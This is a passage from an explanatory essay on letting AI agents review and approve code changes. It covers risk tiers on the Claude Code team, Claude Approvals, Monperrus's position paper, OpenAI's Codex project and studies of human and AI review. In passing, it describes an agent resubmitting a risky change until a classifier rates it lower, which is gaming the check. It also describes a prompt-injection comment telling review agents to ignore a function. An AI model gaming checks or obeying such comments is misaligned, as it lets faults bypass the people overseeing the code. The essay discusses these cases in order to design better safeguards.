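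A misclassified change still has to pass the tests and both automated reviews. In Techzine's authentication example, a review agent flagged the line as critical and the team corrected it before the merge. A second human reader might well have missed the line because it looked routine.

The automated layers are less independent than they seem, because Claude drafts, reviews and votes. paddo objects that agents running the same model share its blind spots, so five votes can repeat one mistake. He had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of 51 such reviews, 45 found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and 29 found a serious one. One of the bugs was a file path that let one user read another's files, much like the error in the shop's permissions.

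He acknowledges that these counts are rough. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. The sample also provides no evidence about low-risk changes in particular. Still, it gives reason to doubt that another vote by the same model can replace a person on a misclassified change.

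@IT reports that the team also has no mechanism yet to tighten approval automatically when reverts or incidents rise, and that the engineers hope to have one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

Vercel also requires human approval for changes to certain parts of its system. VirtusLab, a software consultancy, instead recommends a classifier that learns from a team's incidents and sorts changes into green, yellow and red. Green changes can merge with automatic approval, while yellow ones get a human review within an hour. Incident history can reveal a dangerous file that nobody thought to list, but a new service would look safe just because it has not failed yet.

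VirtusLab also wants the classifier to give the same change the same rating on every run. Otherwise an agent could resubmit a risky change until it received a lower rating. The consultancy's target of at least 60% green changes is harder to defend, because a team that falls short can meet it by loosening the classifier. VirtusLab would compare the classifier with human reviews every month, but the comparison would reveal risky changes marked green only if people also reviewed a sample of the green ones.

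In Anthropic's repositories, the owners of the code decide which low-risk changes may merge on automated checks alone. According to Anthropic's customer guide *ai in the pr review loop*, the tech lead should write the review policy and set the threshold for human involvement. Whoever sets the threshold approves a whole class of changes in advance, so an edit to the policy deserves at least as much scrutiny as the riskiest change it allows to merge without human review.

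In November 2026 Anthropic began offering customers a similar arrangement. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes Claude Approvals, a test version of an agent that approves routine changes according to a policy file and refers riskier ones to a person. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, and recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode before requiring the agent's approval to merge.

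### "You land it, you own it"

The Claude Code team follows the rule "You land it, you own it", so whoever merges a small or medium-sized change normally fixes it if something goes wrong. Incident reviews examine the whole system rather than looking for a person to blame, according to @IT.

This keeps a named owner but no longer requires her to have read every line. It partly answers the complaint that approvers take the blame for other people's decisions, because the owner is the person who chose to merge. It doesn't meet Zaremba-Pike's standard, because he also expects the owner to know how the change might fail.

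The rule gives each change an owner but does not require a second opinion. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. Under GitHub's rule for Copilot, that person's approval would not count if she had requested the change. A company whose ISO 27001 auditors expect a different person behind each approval, as Randall describes, would probably struggle to adopt this part of the process.

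When engineers read less code, they may also lose the shared knowledge that Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees valued. Wang accepts that building this knowledge is one of the two jobs of code review. But nobody on the team has a complete mental model of Claude Code, and the team thinks nobody needs one, a claim InfoQ used as the headline of *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Engineers who want to understand part of the code ask Claude, which explains the current code within a few minutes. Many also work in open channels, where colleagues can follow what they are building and join in.

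Risk tiers have an advantage here over dropping human review altogether, because people still read the code where a failure would do the most harm and so keep some knowledge of it. But judging a dangerous change often requires knowing the ordinary code around it. To approve the shop's new access rights, a reviewer has to know which pages rely on them, and she may never have read those pages if they were added as low-tier changes. Claude can list them for her, but she then depends on the model whose work she is meant to check.

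### What the team measures

To see whether the process saves human time, the team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they leave and how long each request waits for a person. It looks at the 95th percentile of approvals as well as the median, because the median doesn't show the few changes that take up many reviewers. The team also tracks the rates of reverts and incidents because, Wang explains, if they rise, the team has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it.

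From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and Wang reports no comparison group, but they are evidence against the simplest fear, that reverts would rise sharply as people read less of the code.

They are weaker evidence that the risk tiers caused the improvement. Anthropic released several new models between June and September, and changes written by a better model would need fewer reverts under any process. If agents also produced more small, harmless changes, the share of changes reverted would fall even if the dangerous ones were no safer. The figure also combines all the tiers, so it doesn't show how changes turned out when no person approved them.

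The share of changes reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. The revert rate also leaves out faults that engineers handle by turning off a flag or releasing a quick fix instead of reverting the change. The incident rate should include the more serious of these, but the headline result covers only reverts.

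### Thirty thousand changes a day

The strongest pressure to let changes merge without human approval comes from the volume of changes. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. These figures are for the company's monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects. Claude Code has its own repository, so its review process does not explain these figures.

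The comparison probably overstates the lasting increase. A blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, also titled *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The early-September level is about seven times the May average, and the peak is about twelve times that average.

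Even the lower figure is far more than people could read. At five minutes per change, reviewing 17,000 changes a day would take about 1,400 hours, or the full working day of about 177 people. But few companies handle that many changes. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that code pushes on its platform rose by 50% over the past year.

Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes another Anthropic project, a two-week effort in August in which engineers approved all of the more than 3,000 changes they merged. The team says that none caused an incident for customers or had to be rolled back. The engineers merged a little over 200 changes a day, which would take about 18 hours a day to read at five minutes each. A small team could manage that. The engineers also kept risky changes behind flags and released the riskiest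 to employees first, so human approval was not the only protection.

Testing every change before the merge also becomes difficult at high volume. Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* gives the example of a team that can run two builds an hour but receives ten changes an hour, so it cannot test each change separately, however it orders the queue. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's CI jobs increased 25-fold in six months, and that it patched its test-selection service three times before it found a lasting solution.

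Anthropic replaced Git, the usual version control system, with its own system, Scion, for its monorepo. A conventional merge queue locks the whole repository while it adds a change, which doesn't work when thousands of changes arrive in parallel. Anthropic therefore concentrates its automated testing between merge and deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. Anthropic's review tool can also distinguish a change that only edits comments from one that touches sensitive logic.

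The seven people who built Scion now review the intent of each change rather than its lines. All of them consider Claude the better programmer, but they kept control of the overall design and often had to stop Claude when it broke a core constraint or overcomplicated something. This way of reviewing is closer to the early involvement that Zaremba-Pike recommends than to reading finished code, and it depends on engineers who understand the system well enough to notice a broken constraint.

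Moving most testing after the merge also means that whoever approves the merge has to decide before the results are in, and a faulty change may need to be reverted even though no customer ever used it. For the permissions change, the shop would do better to require its two approvals before deployment, when the approvers can see the test results and no customer's address is exposed yet.

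## The case for agents reviewing agents while people set the standards

On the Claude Code team, an ordinary product change still needs one human approval. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, proposes that review agents, instead of people, approve incremental features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactors (edits that reorganise code without changing what it does). The online shop's date filter is an incremental feature, so an agent could approve it unless it crossed a risk threshold that people had set. Developers would spend their time stating requirements precisely and judging the results as a whole, rather than reading the code line by line.

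### Monperrus's argument step by step

His paper is a position paper with no new experiments. Monperrus argues that agents can meet all the goals Bacchelli and Bird documented, and do so more cheaply. A person usually reads only the edited lines, while an agent can also read the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function the change touches. The agent can then write a fix and run the tests instead of leaving a comment for someone else. Linters already enforce formatting, and agents can also enforce naming conventions and proper library use.

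Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects. Early systems solved under 2% of them, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025. But agents in SWE-bench are given a description of the problem and graded by running the project's tests, whereas a reviewer has to find problems that nobody has reported. He also cites studies of reviewing from 2022 and 2023, in which models wrote comments about as good as those of trained reviewers on part of the test material. Today's agents are probably better than that, but these studies don't show which faults a team would miss without a human reader.

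He next criticizes the arrangement that most companies try first, in which an agent writes the code and a person reviews it. A model can produce hundreds of plausible, consistent lines containing an error that no one would notice by reading them. The reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long. Faster agents also lengthen the review queue, which leaves less time for each change. But his source for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code is a 2015 paper on reviews at Microsoft. The paper supports his view that human reviewers find few deep bugs, but it predates coding agents by years. If human review is weak, a team has a reason to add a better check, but it still needs evidence that an agent would provide one.

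Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. As agents catch more faults, human reviewers have fewer left to find, but their reviews take as much time as before. Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes is already not worth the time it takes, but he does not estimate the time or the benefit.

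He also overstates the agents' advantage when he calls their reviews instantaneous and deterministic. Anthropic says its review service costs $15–25 and takes 20 minutes on average, which is still far quicker than waiting a day for a colleague. Separate runs of the same model can find different bugs, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

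Critics object that agents may not grasp a system's long-term design or notice that a change violates users' privacy. Monperrus replies that reviewers rarely catch such problems in a pull request anyway. He would settle the design in design documents and dedicated architecture reviews, and address ethical questions when people write the requirements and again when they monitor the released product. Zaremba-Pike also wants human judgment before the code exists, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. But many teams have no architecture reviews, and a team that stops reviewing pull requests without adding an earlier check has less oversight than before.

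### Giving agents the right to approve

Monperrus says that platforms such as GitHub and GitLab must treat agents as full reviewers if agents are to take over reviewing. An agent needs a cryptographically signed identity, the ability to write to the platform's audit log, and the same power as a person to approve a change, request edits or block a merge. He also wants agents to deliver their findings as structured data with confidence scores, rather than in comment threads that imitate a conversation. A team could then search its whole review history for recurring faults.

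GitHub now provides some of this. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approvals count toward a merge. An enterprise can forbid such approvals everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations. An organisation can allow them in all or selected repositories, or let each repository's administrators decide.

GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced a November update that lets other programs identify Copilot's output through GitHub's API. Agents still fit awkwardly into a system built around people's accounts. When a bot opens a pull request and the review starts automatically, GitHub has no licensed user to attribute the review to, so it bills the organisation.

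When Anthropic launched its review service in March 2026, it called approval "still a human call", but by November it was offering Claude Approvals. If a team also turns on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

People set the standards for this service in a policy file, which Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes. Each rule specifies file paths, how many people must approve changes to them, and whether Claude may approve. A rule can also depend on the size of the change, who opened it, or a classifier's estimate of its risk. If several rules match, the strictest applies. The service reads the policy from the repository's default branch, so an agent can't loosen the rules for its own pull request by editing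 the file in the same change.

The settings are easy to misread, though. The author can satisfy a rule that requires one person, so the rule doesn't guarantee a second opinion. A rule that lets Claude approve does not start a review, so Anthropic warns that Claude can approve a change "that nothing has reviewed". To prevent this, the team must make Claude's approval depend on a passed review.

### A product with no hand-written code

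OpenAI has tried something close to what Monperrus proposes. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how his team there built a software product with Codex, the company's coding agent, which wrote every line, including tests and documentation. The team made its first commit in late August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, and the engineers and their agents had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

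Codex first reviewed its own change, then requested reviews from other agents. It answered their comments and revised the code until all the reviewing agents were satisfied. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and over time the team handed almost all reviewing to agents. The agents often merged their own work. They were supposed to call in a person only when a decision required judgment, a condition Lopopolo doesn't define.

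Few conditions could block a merge. If a test failed intermittently, the team often dealt with it in a later run instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo justifies this by arguing that agents can correct a mistake with little effort, while waiting for a person takes a lot of time. He adds that the same practice would be irresponsible in a team that produced code more slowly.

The engineers chose what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the outcomes. When Codex struggled, they looked for a missing tool or document and had Codex add it. Checking the product by hand soon became the bottleneck, so they enabled Codex to run the application, operate it through a browser and read its logs. Codex could then record a video of a bug, fix it and record another video of the result. They also had Codex write linters to enforce the architecture and run agents that kept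 the documentation current.

At first, the engineers still spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, because Codex copied existing patterns, including bad ones. They later gave most of the cleanup to background agents too. Agents had reviewed this code before it was merged, so their approval evidently didn't guarantee that it met the engineers' standards.

This is a first-person account by a member of the team, published by the company that sells Codex. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. The saving of nine-tenths is the team's estimate, and nobody built the same product by hand for comparison. Lopopolo gives no rates for incidents, reverts or escaped bugs. He cautions that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and says nobody yet knows how well such a system's design will stay coherent over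 several years.

His report does show that a small team can build and maintain a sizeable working product with almost no human code review. That is much easier when the users are tolerant colleagues who can report a broken release and wait for the fix. If a faulty permission exposed the address of one of the shop's customers, fixing the permission wouldn't undo the exposure.

### How several agents review one change

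Asking a model whether a change looks good tends to produce a mix of real faults, guesses and matters of taste. Most current services therefore search for faults first, then decide which ones to report in a separate step.

In the service that Anthropic sells, each of the parallel agents looks for a different class of fault. One might trace the logic while another looks for security holes. The agents can report faults they are unsure of, because a verification step then checks each one against what the code does and discards the false alarms. The service merges duplicate findings and ranks the rest. "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging, a "nit" is a minor problem, and a third label marks bugs that predate the change.

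That last label is useful because agents read beyond the edited lines. Anthropic reports that in TrueNAS storage software, the service found an older error next to the code under review that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation. The service finds issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines.

GitHub sells three versions of a similar process. Help Net Security reports the company's figures:

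| Tier | Reviewers | How Copilot filters findings | Issues caught (estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four | Vote among the reviewers | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three | Another agent checks them | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight, across three models | Another agent checks and combines them | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests but Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

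The choice of filter matters most for a fault that is hard to see. Suppose a change to the shop's permissions lets every customer read every order, and only one of Lite's four reviewers notices. The vote can discard that reviewer's warning. In Balanced, the checking agent could open the file that defines the permissions and confirm the fault. It can also dismiss a false alarm this way. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, and the checking agent dropped the warning because another file already handled that case.

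Monperrus would have several agents agree before a change is approved, so a single objection would stop the merge, whereas in Lite a single objection may never reach the author. Voting makes sense for a tool that comments on changes, since too many false alarms would lead developers to ignore it. A team that lets agents approve changes should give more weight to a single objection.

### How developers responded to CodeRabbit

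The vendors' figures come from their own tests. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study cited here, examined CodeRabbit, which was the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace in March 2026. The study covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments, with developers' replies, from 10,191 pull requests in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. The researchers classified 297 of the comments by hand and had a language model, GPT-5.1, label the rest after checking that its labels largely matched theirs.

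Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% led to a discussion with colleagues. In 42% of the 17,500 rejections, the suggestion was valid but unwelcome, for instance because the developer had deliberately left out error handling in a prototype. In the other 58%, the suggestion was redundant, outside the scope of the pull request, or based on a fault that did not exist.

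There were 7,570 false positives, about a quarter of all the comments in the sample. Lin and colleagues trace them to four causes:

- In 43.4% of cases, CodeRabbit misunderstood the code directly under review. It warned, for example, that a function used two items the file no longer imported, when the developer had removed the function.
- In 43.0%, it did not understand the system's overall design or behaviour.
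- In 10.3%, it could not see relevant code in another file.
- In 3.3%, it overlooked something about how the project was being developed.

Better models and a verification step should reduce reading errors, and access to the whole repository should reduce errors involving other files. Errors about the design are harder to prevent, because the relevant knowledge may exist only in a developer's head. Lopopolo's team had the same problem with Codex, which couldn't use anything it couldn't read, so they moved decisions from chat threads into the repository.

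The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, and the data end a year before Copilot could approve anything, so the current rejection rate may well be lower. Anthropic says its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the review service's findings as incorrect. The two rates are hard to compare, because Anthropic's figure leaves out wrong findings that developers ignore without marking. The CodeRabbit study may instead overstate rejections, because developers replied to only about 9% of the 332,693 comments the researchers started with, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

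A developer's rejection of a review comment doesn't prove that the comment was wrong. One supposed false positive was a security warning against putting a user's identifier in a certain field. The developer answered that the program would need the identifier there later, which explains the choice but doesn't show that it was safe.

The results are also better for agents than the rejection rate suggests. Functional defects made up 43.3% of CodeRabbit's comments, and developers accepted 36.2% of those. In Bacchelli and Bird's sample from Microsoft, only 14% of human comments concerned defects. CodeRabbit found many faults but also raised many false alarms, so developers had to read its comments and reject more than half of them.

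If the author is also an agent, someone or something else has to reject incorrect review comments. The Claude Code team found that its agents act on every review comment. CodeRabbit once warned that code loading a list page by page could loop forever, and the developer replied that the server already prevented it. An agent that acted on that warning would have rewritten working code. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best one identified 87% of the rejected comments, but developers had accepted or discussed 32% of the comments it flagged. If the test comments had the same mix as the full sample, a team using this model as a filter would lose about half of the useful comments.

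The study counts faults that CodeRabbit reported wrongly, but none of this measures the faults it missed. Missed faults matter most for approval, because they do harm when an agent approves the change.

### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

If the author and reviewer run on the same model, they may share its blind spots, as paddo objected. Monperrus accepts that this can happen with security holes and recommends specialised reviewers for them.

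Suppose an agent puts a serious fault into 10 of every 100 changes, and its reviewer generally catches 80% of serious faults. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's habits, two of those ten faulty changes get through. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the kinds of fault this agent tends to make, eight get through, even though the reviewer's general score is the same.

GitHub's figures suggest that agents tend to miss the same issues. If eight reviewers each missed 60% of issues independently, all eight would miss the same issue less than 2% of the time. Max, which uses eight reviewers, misses an estimated 33%. The checking stage probably discards some correct findings, but it would have to discard a great many to explain the whole difference. Some bugs are probably hard for every current model.

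Adding a reviewing model from a second company helps somewhat. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ReviewBench, a benchmark built around 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. Help Net Security reports that, with a budget of $3 per review, the two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. The pair therefore missed about an eighth fewer critical bugs. This is better evidence than paddo's test, in which other companies' models found bugs in changes that Claude had already reviewed, because GitHub held the budget constant. In paddo's test, another pass by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

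But GitHub compared reviewers and not authors, so its result doesn't show whether a model is especially poor at reviewing its own work. To measure that, researchers would need to give the same agent-written changes, with known faults, to the model that wrote them, another company's model and a person, then compare which faults each one missed. OpenAI's team would be a natural choice to try this, since Codex reviewed its own changes first.

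Some blind spots come from the instructions rather than the model. Suppose the developer who requests the shop's date filter forgets to mention that cancelled orders must stay visible until the customer has received a refund. The drafting agent hides them, and every review agent finds that the code does what the request asked. A different model would not help, but a colleague who had worked on refunds might notice the problem. Monperrus would have people handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, but those changes are hard to recognise because an agent cannot know that a requirement is missing if nobody wrote it down.

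An attacker can also create a blind spot on purpose through prompt injection, by hiding an instruction to the model in the material it reads, such as a code comment that tells reviewers to ignore the next function. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers don't have this weakness. Adding more agents offers limited protection, because they all read the same comment. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they accept code from strangers, though Monperrus also argues that agent review would relieve their overstretched maintainers. Such a project could let agents comment on everyone's changes but approve only those from known contributors, which a Claude Approvals policy can already do.

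## What human reviewers read and what they catch

Leaving strangers' changes to a human approver protects a project only if that person reads them closely enough to notice faults. The same is true of the named owner of a change, and of the two approvers the Claude Code team requires for its riskiest code. If most approvers barely look, mandatory approval adds delay but little safety, and Monperrus has a good case for dropping it.

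### Written reviews of agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews on 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
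| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | – |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

About 84% of the pull requests therefore had either no recorded review or a review only by agents. The paper's text gives the share of mixed reviews as 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests, but the correct figure is 31.09% (4,034 of 12,975), as the paper's table shows. The error probably came from writing the count, 4,034, as a percentage.

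Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not tell a silent approval from no review at all. The 84% may therefore include changes that a maintainer read, ran on her own machine and merged without commenting. They also did not limit the count to merged pull requests, so some of the unreviewed changes may never have entered the code.

A comment doesn't prove that someone examined the code. Of the 11,118 comments people left, 28% gave instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, and 7% dealt with other automation. The remaining 65% included detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues tried to separate real assessments from such remarks, but gave up because the people labelling the comments often disagreed.

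Written human review was uncommon for both agents' and people's pull requests in the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two. The records show people taking part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of other people's. The earlier figures therefore may not mean that maintainers neglect AI-written code in particular.

Pull requests written by people and those written by agents differed more in the kind of review they got. Among reviewed pull requests, a quarter of those written by people had comments only from people, compared with 8% of those written by agents. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent what to do, while such comments almost never appeared on pull requests written by people. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to who wrote them.

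### A company that doubled its output

A company's own records can include approvals given without comment, which can't be counted from open-source comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

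The company reached that point in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. He and his colleagues cautiously estimate that AI use increased pull requests per developer by about 46%. The rest of the increase may reflect other changes at the company.

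Including new hires, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI systems reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

People reviewed a smaller share of changes but a larger number of them. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had about 310 at the end. If the shares and the volumes cover the same period, people reviewed about 89 of the first 100 and 211 of the later 310, and the number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99.

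The extra human reviews were mostly approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and AI tools may have left fewer small mistakes to comment on. But reviewers also had more pull requests to read, and the median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so they probably did not read them all as carefully as before.

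When people reviewed AI-written changes at all, they seem to have given them at least as much attention as other changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. This is a correlation, because the company chose which changes to label and the AI-written ones may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

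### What flat revert rates can show

Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests despite the drop in human review, and developers who adopted AI did not have a larger share of reverts afterwards. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He et al. claim no more than that. If the missing human reviews had been stopping many obviously broken changes, engineers would probably have had to revert many more changes.

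A smaller loss of quality could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that 2% of changes normally need a revert, and that the rate rises to 3% among the fifth of changes that no longer get a human review. Those changes would need 50% more reverts, but the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.2%, which ordinary month-to-month fluctuation could hide.

Engineers also revert only the faults they notice. Nobody would revert the online shop's faulty permission until somebody found the leak, which might take a year. Engineers may never revert code that works today but makes next year's changes harder. The same limits apply to the falling revert rate on the Claude Code team.

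Even if quality held steady, there could be several reasons. The company may have dropped human review mainly for harmless changes, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or people may never have caught many serious defects, which would fit what Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft. A company could tell these explanations apart by randomly choosing which low-risk changes get a human review, then tracking the faults in both groups for several months.

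### Whom reviewers trust

Approval records show little about how reviewers decide. The survey by Rahman and colleagues covers this, and a second paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports further answers. The two papers have identical sample figures, so they should count as one survey, not two studies that confirm each other.

About 53% of respondents said they start with high or very high trust that a person's pull request is correct, while 16% said the same of an AI system's. For AI-written changes, 58% named the expertise of the person who prompted the agent as a source of trust, and 32% named the tool's reputation.

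Respondents also said they accept different evidence for AI-written changes than for people's. Asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a person's change enough, 41% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour. For an AI-written change, only 24% chose tests, while 55% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. For complicated logic, more respondents still said they run or inspect the tests of AI-written changes (65%) than of people's (52%). More also said they rewrite part of the logic to check it (21% compared with 11%).

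Reviewers seem to use tests to investigate AI-written code but not to approve it just because the tests pass. That is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests, because those tests may only confirm its mistakes, as in the cases Randall saw.

The survey also asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if all the automated checks had passed. The table gives the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely".

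| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactor meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code in which several tasks run at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

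The gap is widest for refactors. The author of a refactor claims that the program still does everything it did before, but passing tests support that claim only for the behaviour they cover. A reviewer may take a trusted colleague's word for the rest. The gap is small for security-sensitive code because few respondents would accept such a change from anyone without an explanation, which is what supporters of risk tiers would want.

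The effect of authorship is probably smaller than the differences in the table. The question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, which may have prompted people to ask for it. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits.

### Who does the checking

About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the rise moderate or significant. An author can now produce a change in minutes and leave someone else to work out what it is for, whether the tests cover the dangerous part and who will maintain it. Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work "reviewability debt". One respondent complained of authors who save themselves ten minutes but take up an hour of the reviewer's time.

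Many reviewers have responded by refusing to start until the author has done more. Two-thirds want AI-written changes to pass the automated tests first, and 57% want a clear description. 65% of reviewers are more likely to postpone or skip a review if the description is vague, generic and seemingly AI-written, and about half react the same way to a very large change that the author hasn't divided up.

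Reviewers are also wary of newcomers who seem to submit an agent's work without following up on it. More than half said they would first ask such a contributor to show that she understands the change, but only 13% would close a submission just because it looked like unedited AI output. When judging whether a newcomer's AI-written change is credible, 82% said they give a lot of weight to a professional response to the first feedback, 81% to evidence of testing, and only 23% to an active GitHub profile. A contributor can now have an agent write a fluent description with almost no effort, so the description is no longer strong evidence of how much work she did.

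Some reviewers also teach less. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about how an author's effort affects them, 45% described reviewing AI output as more like an audit than a collaboration. One reviewer now writes a single checklist for low-effort submissions instead of many line comments. This saves time, but it weakens the second purpose Bacchelli and Bird found for code review, since nobody learns much about the system from a checklist.

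More than half of the survey respondents said they reason through every critical case before approving AI-written code, but they may be unusually conscientious and may overstate how careful they are. At the company that He and colleagues studied, only about a fifth of pull requests received a written human comment. Both findings can be true, since a reviewer may think hard and write nothing. But reviewers whose workload has doubled can't think hard about every change, so the survey is probably a better guide to what they do when they have time.

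### Approval by habit

Permission prompts are the easiest approvals to give without thinking, because an agent may ask for dozens in a day and nearly all of them are harmless. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of these prompts. The rate alone doesn't show whether users are reading the prompts carefully or approving them out of habituation, in which people stop reading a warning because it has never mattered before.

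Suppose 30 of a thousand prompts are dangerous. Users who read every prompt would reject exactly those 30, while users who rejected 30 at random without reading would stop about one dangerous prompt on average. Anthropic would record a 97% approval rate in both cases. To find out which kind of user it has, a company would need to slip in some harmless prompts that look dangerous and count how often users reject them.

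People should be less likely to approve prompts by reflex when they see them rarely. This is an argument for Claude Code's automatic mode, but a company would need to run the same test to find out whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Besides becoming habituated to large numbers of requests, reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence to reject it is available. The experiment by Singh and colleagues that Rahman and colleagues cite, which labelled code revisions as human or AI work, is some evidence against this. If developers deferred to machines, they should have accepted more incorrect revisions when the label said AI. The label had no clear effect, although greater complexity did lead developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

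The reviewers' mistakes therefore seem to come more from difficulty following the code than from trust in its author. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they believed a machine had written them, though that machine was an automatic repair tool that predated large language models.

Perry and colleagues found stronger evidence of misplaced trust when they gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. A developer who has worked with an assistant on a change may therefore judge it poorly, which supports GitHub's rule that the person who requested a change from Copilot can't give the required approval.

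In none of these experiments had an AI reviewer already examined the change before a person opened it, though this is now common. At He and colleagues' company, 84% of pull requests had an AI review by the end. A person who sees that the AI reviewer found nothing may read less carefully, or may spend the time saved on the design. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of developers the same faulty change, showing only one group an AI review that reports no problems, and comparing how many people in each group notice the fault.

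### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

Reviewers can also reject changes that they know have passed automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment in which maintainers would have turned down roughly half of such changes.

METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, recruited four active maintainers of three well-known Python projects. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from the SWE-bench benchmark that people had checked for unfair tests. The maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which were which. The maintainers read the code on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason.

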